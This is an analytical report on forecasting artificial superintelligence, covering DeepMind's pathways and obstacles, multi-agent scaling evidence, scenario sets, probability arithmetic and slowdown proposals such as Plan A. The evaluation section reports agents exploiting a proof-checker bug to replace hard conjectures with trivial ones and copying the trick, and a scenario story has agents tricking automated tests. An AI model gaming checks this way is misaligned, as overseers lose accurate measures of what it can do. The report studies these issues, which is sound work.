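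Extra computing power achieves little if a system uses it badly. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. Even if its computing power grew tenfold each year, it could look one more move ahead only about every year and a half. Strong chess programs avoid this by ignoring most of the possible moves. Genewein and colleagues conclude that more computing power would be enough to reach ASI in theory, but that in practice individual systems will need better methods too.

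Those methods could be additions to current models or a new paradigm. One candidate is a newer group of "linear-time" designs for handling long texts. Doubling a text's length only doubles the computation these designs need, but it quadruples the computation a standard transformer needs to relate each word to all the others. Other candidates would give AI a very large external memory, or an internal model of the world in which it could try out plans.

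The DeepMind team considers it nearly impossible to predict paradigm shifts. A new method may show its value only at large scale, which requires spending heavily before anyone knows whether it works. The team still thinks the pathway should not be dismissed, and recommends studying limits that apply to any method. Forecasters who believe ASI needs a new paradigm should include this uncertainty as a late, very wide hump in the distribution. Leaving it out for lack of data would make the forecast look more precise than it is.

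### Three forms of recursive improvement

The growth models and simulations in earlier sections mostly concern AI that writes better software. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of recursive improvement and compare them to the ways people became more capable.

The first pathway is improvement through code and designs, which resembles genetic evolution. AI can write better training algorithms or design better chips for its successors. An AI could change its own code quickly and deliberately, unlike human genes, which change slowly and without a plan. AlphaEvolve, for example, already uses language models to search for better algorithms.

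The second pathway is improvement through data, which resembles culture. In DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, for example, a neural network suggests promising moves, and a search explores them and finds better ones. The network then learns to suggest those better moves, so the next search starts from a stronger position. This works well in board games because the rules determine who won. It is harder in areas where nobody can easily tell whether the AI's answer has improved.

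The third form is division of labour. Specialised agents may do the same work with less computation, which frees chips for more agents and allows further specialisation. Suppose specialising cuts the computation for each task by 20%, so the same chips can run 1.25 times as many agents. If every later round also saved 20%, ten rounds would multiply the number of agents by about nine. If each round saved only half as much as the one before, the number of agents would never reach 1.6 times the original. The DeepMind team is unsure whether this form matters much for AI. A person needs years to become a specialist, but a general model can often become one with new instructions or a little extra training.

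For all three forms, the team would like "recursive improvement scaling laws" that predict from early data when the gains will level off. This would be hard, since even Li and colleagues' ideal observer may need a long time to detect an explosion.

### Collectives of AI agents

If individual AIs stopped improving at about human level, companies could still run more of them. A company with enough computing power for 1,000 AGIs could run 100 million five years later if effective compute grew tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues compare groups of AGIs to companies and research institutions, which solve problems that no single member could. The AGIs might trade services in a market or work under central direction. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk regularly with 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could.

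This case for collectives rests largely on an analogy with human groups, which benefit from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. Copies of one AI can also work in parallel, but the team leaves open how much they can gain from differences that come only from their instructions.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is the most striking recent evidence. About 10,000 agents worked on it largely autonomously for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That is 880,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it cost "millions of dollars". Mathematicians had not solved the problem in the 26 years since the prize was announced, so on this one problem the system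 came close to what the DeepMind definition of ASI requires. But an ASI would have to do this on virtually all tasks. OpenAI had set its model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems, and that day it announced a solution to one.

The result also doesn't show how much the group contributed. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed their work. People also dispute whether the company benefited from two other mathematicians' unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. To isolate the group's effect, OpenAI would have to give a single agent, or a hundred, the same model and computing budget.

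Proofs suit large groups especially well, because one success is enough and others can check it. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof and their attempts are independent, 10,000 agents will almost certainly find one. If they all think alike and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 1 in 1,000. A group would also gain much less on a question such as which business strategy is best, because nobody could reliably pick out the right answer from thousands.

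*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Depending on one of the parameters, extra agents either keep adding evidence or run into a hard ceiling. A standard statistical formula shows how a ceiling can arise when a team averages its members' estimates:

Effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

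N is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.1, 10 agents are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, 100 to about 9, and 10,000 to about 10.

### Work that agents cannot divide

Some tasks leave little for extra agents to do. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents finished tasks faster when the parts were independent, but gained almost nothing when each step depended on the one before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes the limit:

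Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and n is the number of agents. If s is 10%, even 10,000 agents cannot finish more than ten times as fast as one. The Kimi K2.5 announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes groups of up to 100 agents that finish up to 4.5 times as fast as one. With 100 agents, Amdahl's law would give this speedup if about 21% of the work had to happen in sequence, though the work of coordinating the agents may also limit the speedup.

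Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations, giving each the same computing budget.

| Task | Kind of group | Performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A central coordinator | 81% better |
| Web browsing | Agents that exchange messages directly | 9% better |
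| Step-by-step planning | All four kinds | 39% to 70% worse |

Groups also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mistakes spread easily in groups whose members worked separately, and a coordinator that checked their work reduced this by about three-quarters.

These results weaken the DeepMind pathway less than they seem to. With a fixed budget, each extra agent leaves less computation for the others, but the pathway assumes that total computing power keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that groups of agents do better because they can make good use of more computation, which also makes them more expensive. The 45% threshold also matters little for ASI, because an ASI would have to succeed at tasks that a single AGI usually fails. The losses on planning are a bigger problem for the pathway.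 A larger budget might reduce them, but agents would still have to do the steps in order.

How a group is organised also matters. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that adding identical agents brought diminishing returns and could make results worse, because the agents had to spend more effort on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that a clear structure can limit this effort. At the coding company Cursor, a large group of agents built a web browser from scratch, a task that, unlike a mathematical proof, has no single test to show when it is finished. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software" (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*).

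The evidence so far supports the view that collectives of AI agents can achieve large gains on work they can divide and check, but it is much weaker for the claim that enough AGIs would outperform human organisations at nearly everything.

### Shortages of data, money and ideas

Genewein and colleagues list six obstacles besides deliberate slowdown, which is mainly a political matter. They pair each obstacle with forces that could overcome it.

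| Obstacle | What could overcome it | The team's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Data from AI, simulations and practice | May slow progress without stopping it |
| Rising need for money, chips and energy | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency | Minor or major, depending on the pathway |
| Limits of current methods | Gradual additions or a new paradigm | Unclear |
| Research getting harder | AI researchers | Perhaps only a minor slowdown |
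| No new concepts (the abstraction barrier) | Learning from the physical world, or collectives | Could hold individual AIs near human level |
| No good tests of superhuman ability | AI that helps to create and run tests | Could seriously slow progress |

The team cites an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. AI can generate more, but models trained carelessly on their own output tend to get worse. Developers may avoid this by spending extra computation on improving that output before training on it, as AlphaZero does, or by letting AI learn from its actions in simulations. Both solutions require more computing power, which makes the second obstacle more important.

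The severity of that second obstacle depends on where progress comes from. If progress relies on ever larger models, costs may eventually grow faster than revenue, but if it comes mostly from better methods, ability can grow faster than spending. Buying more chips may also help less than expected, because thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange data and can spend much of their time waiting for it.

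The team agrees with critics that simply scaling up text prediction will not produce AGI. But developers have already added reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, and further additions may be enough. Some problems might instead require a major change to current methods, including false statements presented as fact, hidden instructions that can take control of an agent, and a model's poor awareness of what it doesn't know.

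### Whether AI can keep up as research gets harder

The team's most specific reply to an obstacle concerns research getting harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that a company could add AI researchers far more easily than human ones. It could run 18 times as many within hours by pausing other work on its chips, or within weeks by installing new ones. With tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, the increase would take:

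log(18) / log(10) = 1.26 years, or about 15 months

Part of that growth comes from higher spending, which the team admits should be excluded if cost is held constant. Better hardware and algorithms alone give 4.5-fold growth a year, so an 18-fold increase would take 23 months. Both periods are far shorter than the four decades over which the human workforce grew.

However, the calculation is partly circular because it assumes that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year, when the question is whether research can sustain that pace. If algorithms stopped improving and spending stayed constant, only the 1.5-fold yearly gain from hardware would remain, and the increase would take seven years.

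Moore's law is also an easier case than AI research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over those four decades, so each doubling needed only about 16% more researchers. This corresponds to returns to research (r) of almost 5, compared with central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for AI software. The next table shows how fast the research workforce would have to grow to keep algorithms improving threefold a year.

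| Case | r | Extra researchers for each doubling | Workforce growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 4.8 | 16% | 1.3 times |
| AI software, average of the central estimates | 1.4 | 64% | 2.2 times |
| AI software with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments | About 0.5 | 300% | 9 times |

In the first two cases, growth of 4.5 times a year is more than enough, so the reply holds. In the third, growth of ten times a year is barely enough and 4.5 times is too little. The team limits its argument to the thinking involved in research and notes that AI researchers would still have to run experiments. Its view that harder research may be only a minor obstacle therefore depends on how much experiments slow progress, which the available data are not enough to determine. The team also treats 18 copies of an AI as equal to 18 researchers, although copies may repeat each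 other's ideas and mistakes.

### New concepts and tests beyond human level

The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, another of the DeepMind authors, that AI trained mainly on human writing, as current AI is, may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge in that text from Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that such a model could develop general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

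This thought experiment reveals little about AI in particular, since no single person made that journey either, and it took many generations of people with instruments and experiments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the fairer test of whether an AI with the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could arrive at general relativity. In 2025, he thought it clearly could not. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't change this much, because the DeepMind team regards proving theorems mostly as exploration within concepts that people have supplied.

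If the barrier is real, AI would have to form new concepts from raw observations and check them against the physical world. Progress could then slow to the pace of experiments that computers cannot simulate well enough, such as those that depend on chemical reactions or biological growth. Takeoff would be slower than forecasts based on automated software research predict, even if those forecasts were right about the software.

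The last obstacle is evaluation. Developers improve AI by measuring it, and they cannot easily measure general ability once it exceeds their own. AI may also exploit flaws in the tests. In one study the team describes, AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. An agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

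Forecasters also face the problem of evaluating whether a system is an ASI. The DeepMind definition implies a ten-year comparison with human experts that nobody could run, and the team accepts that people might not easily recognise an ASI. A forecast of when ASI will arrive could therefore remain in dispute long after the predicted date.

### One step or a series of changes

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single step when AGI arrives, because, they say, nobody can rule out that AI will keep improving after AGI. This is a good objection to the idea that AGI would change society once and things would then settle down, but not to a fast takeoff. Ten major changes would be a series whether they took 20 years or one, but a government would have time to respond between them only if they took 20 years. The AI Futures Model's milestones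 also form a series, which could pass within a few years.

Uneven progress gives the claim better support. By autumn 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If abilities keep arriving at such different times, mathematics, medicine and manufacturing will probably change at different times too. Further changes could follow as falling costs spread automation beyond large companies. But rapid recursive improvement could close the gaps between fields, so that all these changes happen within a short period.

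*Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave an earlier account of progress without a single decisive step. Drexler described general intelligence as a comprehensive range of AI services, each built for a limited set of tasks. One service would be developing new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

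The DeepMind team cites Drexler for the idea that a capable collective could emerge from a market in AI services. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) also places Drexler's work under coordination between many agents, and finds that the literature converges on the same four pathways. This only weakly confirms the DeepMind list, because the DeepMind document is one of the three works *Grounded Scaling* cites for that convergence.

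The DeepMind pathway forms a collective from AGIs, each of which can do most cognitive tasks, while the services in Drexler's collective need not be general. Companies have so far mostly trained general models and then given them specialised instructions, which is closer to the DeepMind pathway. But Drexler's account raises a difficulty for every timeline in this field, because if a large set of narrow services could together do everything a person can, there might never be a date on which any one system became an AGI.

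### Whether a map without probabilities can be wrong

The DeepMind document leaves most questions open, but Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level. They also think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. Both judgements would look mistaken if AI reached AGI and then barely improved for 15 years.

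Their statement about timing is much harder to test. They believe that nobody can easily dismiss the possibility of reaching ASI within the next decade or two. People who give ASI a 5% chance by 2046 and people who give it 90% could both agree with this, and no outcome would show that it was wrong.

The team argues against a stop at human level on the grounds that several obstacles would have to block progress at once. For example, if each of the four pathways has a 30% chance of being blocked and the risks are independent, the chance that all four are blocked is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. If one cause would block them all, the chance is 30%. The real risks are probably linked to some extent, because larger models, more agents and more experiments all need chips and energy. The map doesn't show how strong those links are, so a reader has to estimate their strength to judge how likely a stall is.

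A map of pathways can also be wrong because it omits an obstacle. An earlier version of the table of obstacles omitted evaluation, which the authors added after groups of agents exploited automated tests. They call their list incomplete and expect further gaps.

They also recommend finding measurable thresholds that would distinguish one course of events from another. For collectives, a useful threshold would be 10,000 agents continuing to outperform 100 on many kinds of task as computing power grows. For the abstraction barrier, it could be the result of Hassabis's test. Unless thresholds are set in advance, people could interpret almost any course of events afterward as fitting one of the pathways or obstacles.

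## Sets of scenarios and whether to give them probabilities

A map of pathways shows how AI could progress, but a government deciding what to prepare for needs more complete descriptions of the future. Scenario sets provide these by describing several courses of events. The main sets deliberately give no estimate of how likely each scenario is. This avoids false precision, but it leaves planners to work out which futures deserve the most money and attention.

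### How a team builds a scenario set

To build a set of scenarios, a team chooses the most important uncertainties, gives each a few possible values and combines the values. It then removes the combinations that make no sense and writes a few of the rest as stories. This method is called morphological analysis.

To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to policymakers and did not mostly follow from one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding agreement to limit AI development. The nine questions have 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of answers.

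The team then ruled out many combinations. For example, it thought the United States and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could automate AI research. That rule alone removes a quarter of the 512. The team grouped the remaining combinations, revised them with help from 20 outside experts, and ended up with five scenarios with alternative endings.

The team also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought that misuse was more relevant to policy. This is a sensible way to prepare for trouble, but readers can't infer how likely bad outcomes are from how many appear in the set.

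### Three sets compared

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places the centre's five scenarios on two axes: the speed of AI progress and how far a few developers dominate it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, mainly varies the speed. *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) bases its scenarios on six uncertainties.

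| | Özcan and colleagues | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| What varies | Speed and concentration of development | Speed | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation |
| Scenarios | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Slowest progress | Levels off by late 2026 | Stays near the 2025 level until 2030 | Slows after 2028 |
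| Fastest progress | Self-improving AI leads to superintelligence | AI matches or surpasses people at most or all abilities by 2030 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 |
| Probabilities | Considered and rejected | None | Outside the scope |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also presents the OECD's four scenarios, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. The two documents therefore count as a single set of scenarios, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

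Even without probabilities, choosing scenarios involves judging what is likely enough to include. Hobbs and colleagues consider a complete stall plausible, but in the British set even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. The office has therefore treated a stall as either too unlikely or too unimportant to plan for.

AI progress has already exceeded parts of the slowest scenarios. In the OECD's "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 can complete software tasks of about four hours at a 50% success rate. METR's figure for February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper, was 12 hours, and by November it was about 40. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" story, progress levels off by late 2026 because data and investment run short, which has not happened. Readers can check a scenario that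 includes numbers or dates, even if it has no probability.

The faster scenarios are harder to judge. In the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario, AI in 2030 can do many professional computer-based tasks that would take a person a month. If the latest pace continued, METR's time horizon for software tasks would pass a working month by mid-2027, but the OECD scenario covers a much wider range of work.

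### The case for slow diffusion

AI could become very capable long before it changes most people's lives. The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which took decades to transform the economy.

Sarma and colleagues explain this position by arguing that, however capable AI becomes, companies will still need regulators' approval, clear liability rules and time to reorganise their work. Changes to the physical world also require robots, factories and infrastructure. A hospital can buy an AI system in a week, but it may need years to change who makes which decisions and who is responsible for mistakes.

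ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet researchers found minimal effects on the Danish labour market through early 2024. This could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that companies are paying for changes that have yet to benefit them. Supporters of rapid diffusion also argue that far more capable AI could overcome the obstacles itself, for example by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. This cannot be tested with current adoption figures because no such system exists yet.

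Narayanan remains sceptical of rapid transformation. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published in November, Williams (2026) counts him among the "responsible" sceptics, by which he means people who accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that superintelligence will soon arrive and transform the world. Williams is broadly sympathetic to them, but argues that their strongest arguments concern the speed and scale of change rather than its direction, and that none is conclusive.

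Slow diffusion is a better argument against forecasts of sudden economic growth than against forecasts of early superintelligence. AI companies could automate their own research while hospitals, courts and factories changed little. This could be more dangerous, because outsiders would see few signs of a takeoff until the companies released their systems.

The British scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, so they mostly leave out the combination of very capable AI and low adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this combination is possible, and a planner persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would need to add a scenario for it.

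### Whether planners need probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues leave probabilities out because they think the uncertainty is too great to assign them accurately. The Centre for Future Generations omits them because it wants policymakers to consider each future and the decisions that could lead to it. The Government Office for Science also omits them, arguing that probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

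Sarma and colleagues also prefer scenarios to plans built around a single date. They want governments to look for serious scenarios that nobody has prepared for, and they favour measures that would help in many of them, such as hiring technical experts and improving the testing of AI systems.

The case for probabilities is that governments have limited money and staff. Preparing for one future leaves less for others, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. A rough probability helps to show which precautions are worth their cost:

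Lowest probability that justifies preparing = cost of preparing / harm prevented if the event happens

In the invented example below, a government is considering two programmes to prepare in case AI research is automated by 2030. One adviser thinks the chance of this is 10%, and another thinks it is 60%.

| Programme | Cost | Harm prevented | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
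| Monitoring AI companies | £1 billion | £50 billion | 2% |
| Building a large emergency reserve | £10 billion | £25 billion | 40% |

Both advisers should support monitoring, so the government can start it without settling their disagreement. Only the adviser who gives automation a 60% chance should support the reserve. Scenarios alone may therefore justify cheap measures with large benefits, but an expensive measure that helps in only one future requires at least a rough probability of that future.

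Leaving out probabilities also doesn't stop readers from inventing their own. Someone who treats every scenario as equally likely would give the fastest one a 25% chance in the OECD set and a 20% chance in the British set, only because the British set has one more scenario. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted, by contrast, expected AI to reach roughly the levels in "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", two of the four OECD scenarios, although they considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

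Probabilities can still mislead. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. A planner who ignored every outcome below 5% would have been unprepared. But because the forecasters gave a number, others could see how much they had underestimated AI.

### Events that should prompt a new assessment

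Planners can rely less on probabilities if they watch for signs of which scenario is unfolding. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should make a government reconsider its plans. Their examples include two events that would each cast doubt on long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

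However, they warn against using such events as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it.

If the latest pace continues, METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks would pass two work weeks by spring 2027, but OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest a horizon of around two hours. A government that had promised to act when AI could complete "multi-week projects" would have to decide which measure to use, so promising a quick review would be safer than promising a particular response.

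Sarma and colleagues also match each kind of policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should depend on what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that helps people design dangerous pathogens is a concern even before its release. Support for workers can depend on job losses and wage changes, although governments need to build the systems for it years earlier. This approach makes policy depend less on a forecast date, but it works poorly if progress is very fast. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, which would leave too little time for many of these preparations.

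### Combining several pathways into one probability

Someone who wants a probability of ASI has to combine the chances of separate pathways, such as the four in *From AGI to ASI*. In this invented example, a forecaster gives the four pathways chances of 20%, 15%, 25% and 20% of reaching ASI within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how the pathways are related.

| Relationship between the pathways | Calculation | Chance of ASI |
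|---|---|---|
| No two ever succeed together | 20% + 15% + 25% + 20% | 80% |
| Independent | 1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80) | 59% |
| Succeed or fail together as far as possible | The highest of the four chances | 25% |
| Independent, with a separate 30% chance of a general halt | 0.70 × 59% | 41% |

The four individual estimates are the same in every row, but the total ranges from 25% to 80%. The real pathways all need chips and energy, so the total would probably fall between 25% and 59%. That range does not account for anything that could stop all four, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips.

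A single-event takeoff model has a different structure, because several things must all happen. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of automating AI research within ten years. If it does, progress has a 70% chance of accelerating sharply, and if that happens too, the gains have a 60% chance of extending to virtually all other fields in time. The chance of reaching ASI this way is:

0.70 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 29%

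Every step is more likely than not, but the whole chain is unlikely. Each later estimate must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A forecaster who forgets this may count the same doubt several times and get too low a probability for the whole chain.

How a forecaster divides the question can also change the answer. People may hesitate to give a named pathway less than, say, a 10% chance. Four independent pathways at 10% each give a 34% chance that at least one occurs, and eight give 57%. If the forecaster got from four to eight only by splitting each pathway in two, the total should have stayed at 34%. To catch this mistake, the forecaster can estimate the total directly and check that the parts of a divided pathway combine to give its original probability.

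Multiplying the probabilities in a long chain of steps can make ASI look too unlikely. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a total of only 35%, but ASI could still arrive another way if one step fails. A low probability for one chain therefore doesn't imply a low probability of ASI.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding a detail to a story often makes it more convincing, but cannot make it more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance of both events in a longer story, in which the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then it and the United States would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion of Poland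 was only one of the ways a suspension could come about.

The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and scenario writers link events in the same way. In the "Plateau" story, AI companies run out of good data, their agents learn to trick automated tests instead of mastering tasks, and a trade war helps push America towards recession. Investors then withdraw, and a leading company stakes its strategy on one last enormous training run. Each event makes the next seem natural, but if each of the five had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be only about 8%.

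That 8% would apply to this particular story, not to a plateau in general. Progress could also level off because of a war, a shortage of electricity or a limit that nobody has noticed. Broad scenarios such as the OECD's "Progress Stalls" are therefore better suited to probabilities than detailed stories are. Detailed stories are still useful for other purposes, such as working out which official would have to make a decision and what information they would lack.

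### Deliberate slowdown as a condition, an obstacle or a branch

Governments and companies might also choose to slow AI down. Forecasters account for this in three main ways.

| Treatment | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible | When AI could arrive without a slowdown, but not how likely a slowdown is |
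| Obstacle | Hobbs and colleagues list policy among the possible causes of a stall | That a slowdown could delay AI, but not how it would differ from a technical limit |
| Branch | In the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy", a major AI incident leads to much slower growth in training compute | What could cause a slowdown and what might happen afterwards |

The branch is the most useful of these to a government considering a slowdown. "Diplomacy" has one ending in which development continues under careful control and another in which competition drives companies to expand again. The Government Office for Science leaves out British government action so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario.

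The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, turns such a branch into a detailed proposal called Plan A. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this scenario, but would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not acted. The group describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, so 2040 is not the group's new median forecast.

In the slowdown described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI under a limit that both governments raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches about the level of top human geniuses, and use these systems under heavy guard to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

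The plan stops short of the longest possible delay because the agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. The group also estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of existing chips and use them to start its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would make such secret projects easier. The date of 2040 therefore depends both on how long an agreement could last and on how hard superintelligence is to build.

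Readers of the announcement disputed how much time the plan would gain. One argued that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres much less effective. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Uncertainty about whether progress needs large experiments also makes takeoff hard to forecast. If it does need them, both an intelligence explosion without more chips and a way around chip controls become less likely.

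Governments could also slow development without pausing it. For example, they could make companies wait three months before using a new model to build the next one. If each generation of models would otherwise take nine months, ten generations would take ten years instead of seven and a half. If AI had already cut the time for each generation to one month, ten generations would take 40 months instead of ten. The rule would slow a fast takeoff much more than a gradual one, unless companies responded by making each generation a larger advance.

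### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AI can affect its development. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract money and researchers who help bring it about sooner, while forecasts of slow progress may discourage investment.

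A warning can help prevent what it predicts. *AI 2027* predicted a dangerous race to superintelligence, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. If a forecast like this persuaded governments to slow down, the takeoff would not happen when predicted. People might then call the forecast wrong, even though it had the effect its authors wanted.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving one set of probabilities that assumes a slowdown and another that assumes none. Only the set whose assumption comes true can be scored. This is fairer to the forecasters, but if a slowdown succeeded, nobody could check how fast AI would have advanced without it.

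Publishing a probability that countries will reach an international agreement is especially likely to affect whether they do. If experts say that China has only a 5% chance of agreeing to a slowdown, American officials may decide that negotiations are pointless, which makes an agreement even less likely. Officials who use such an estimate should find out whether the experts assumed that those officials would not try to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that it is good to recommend the best policy even if the audience will probably not listen.
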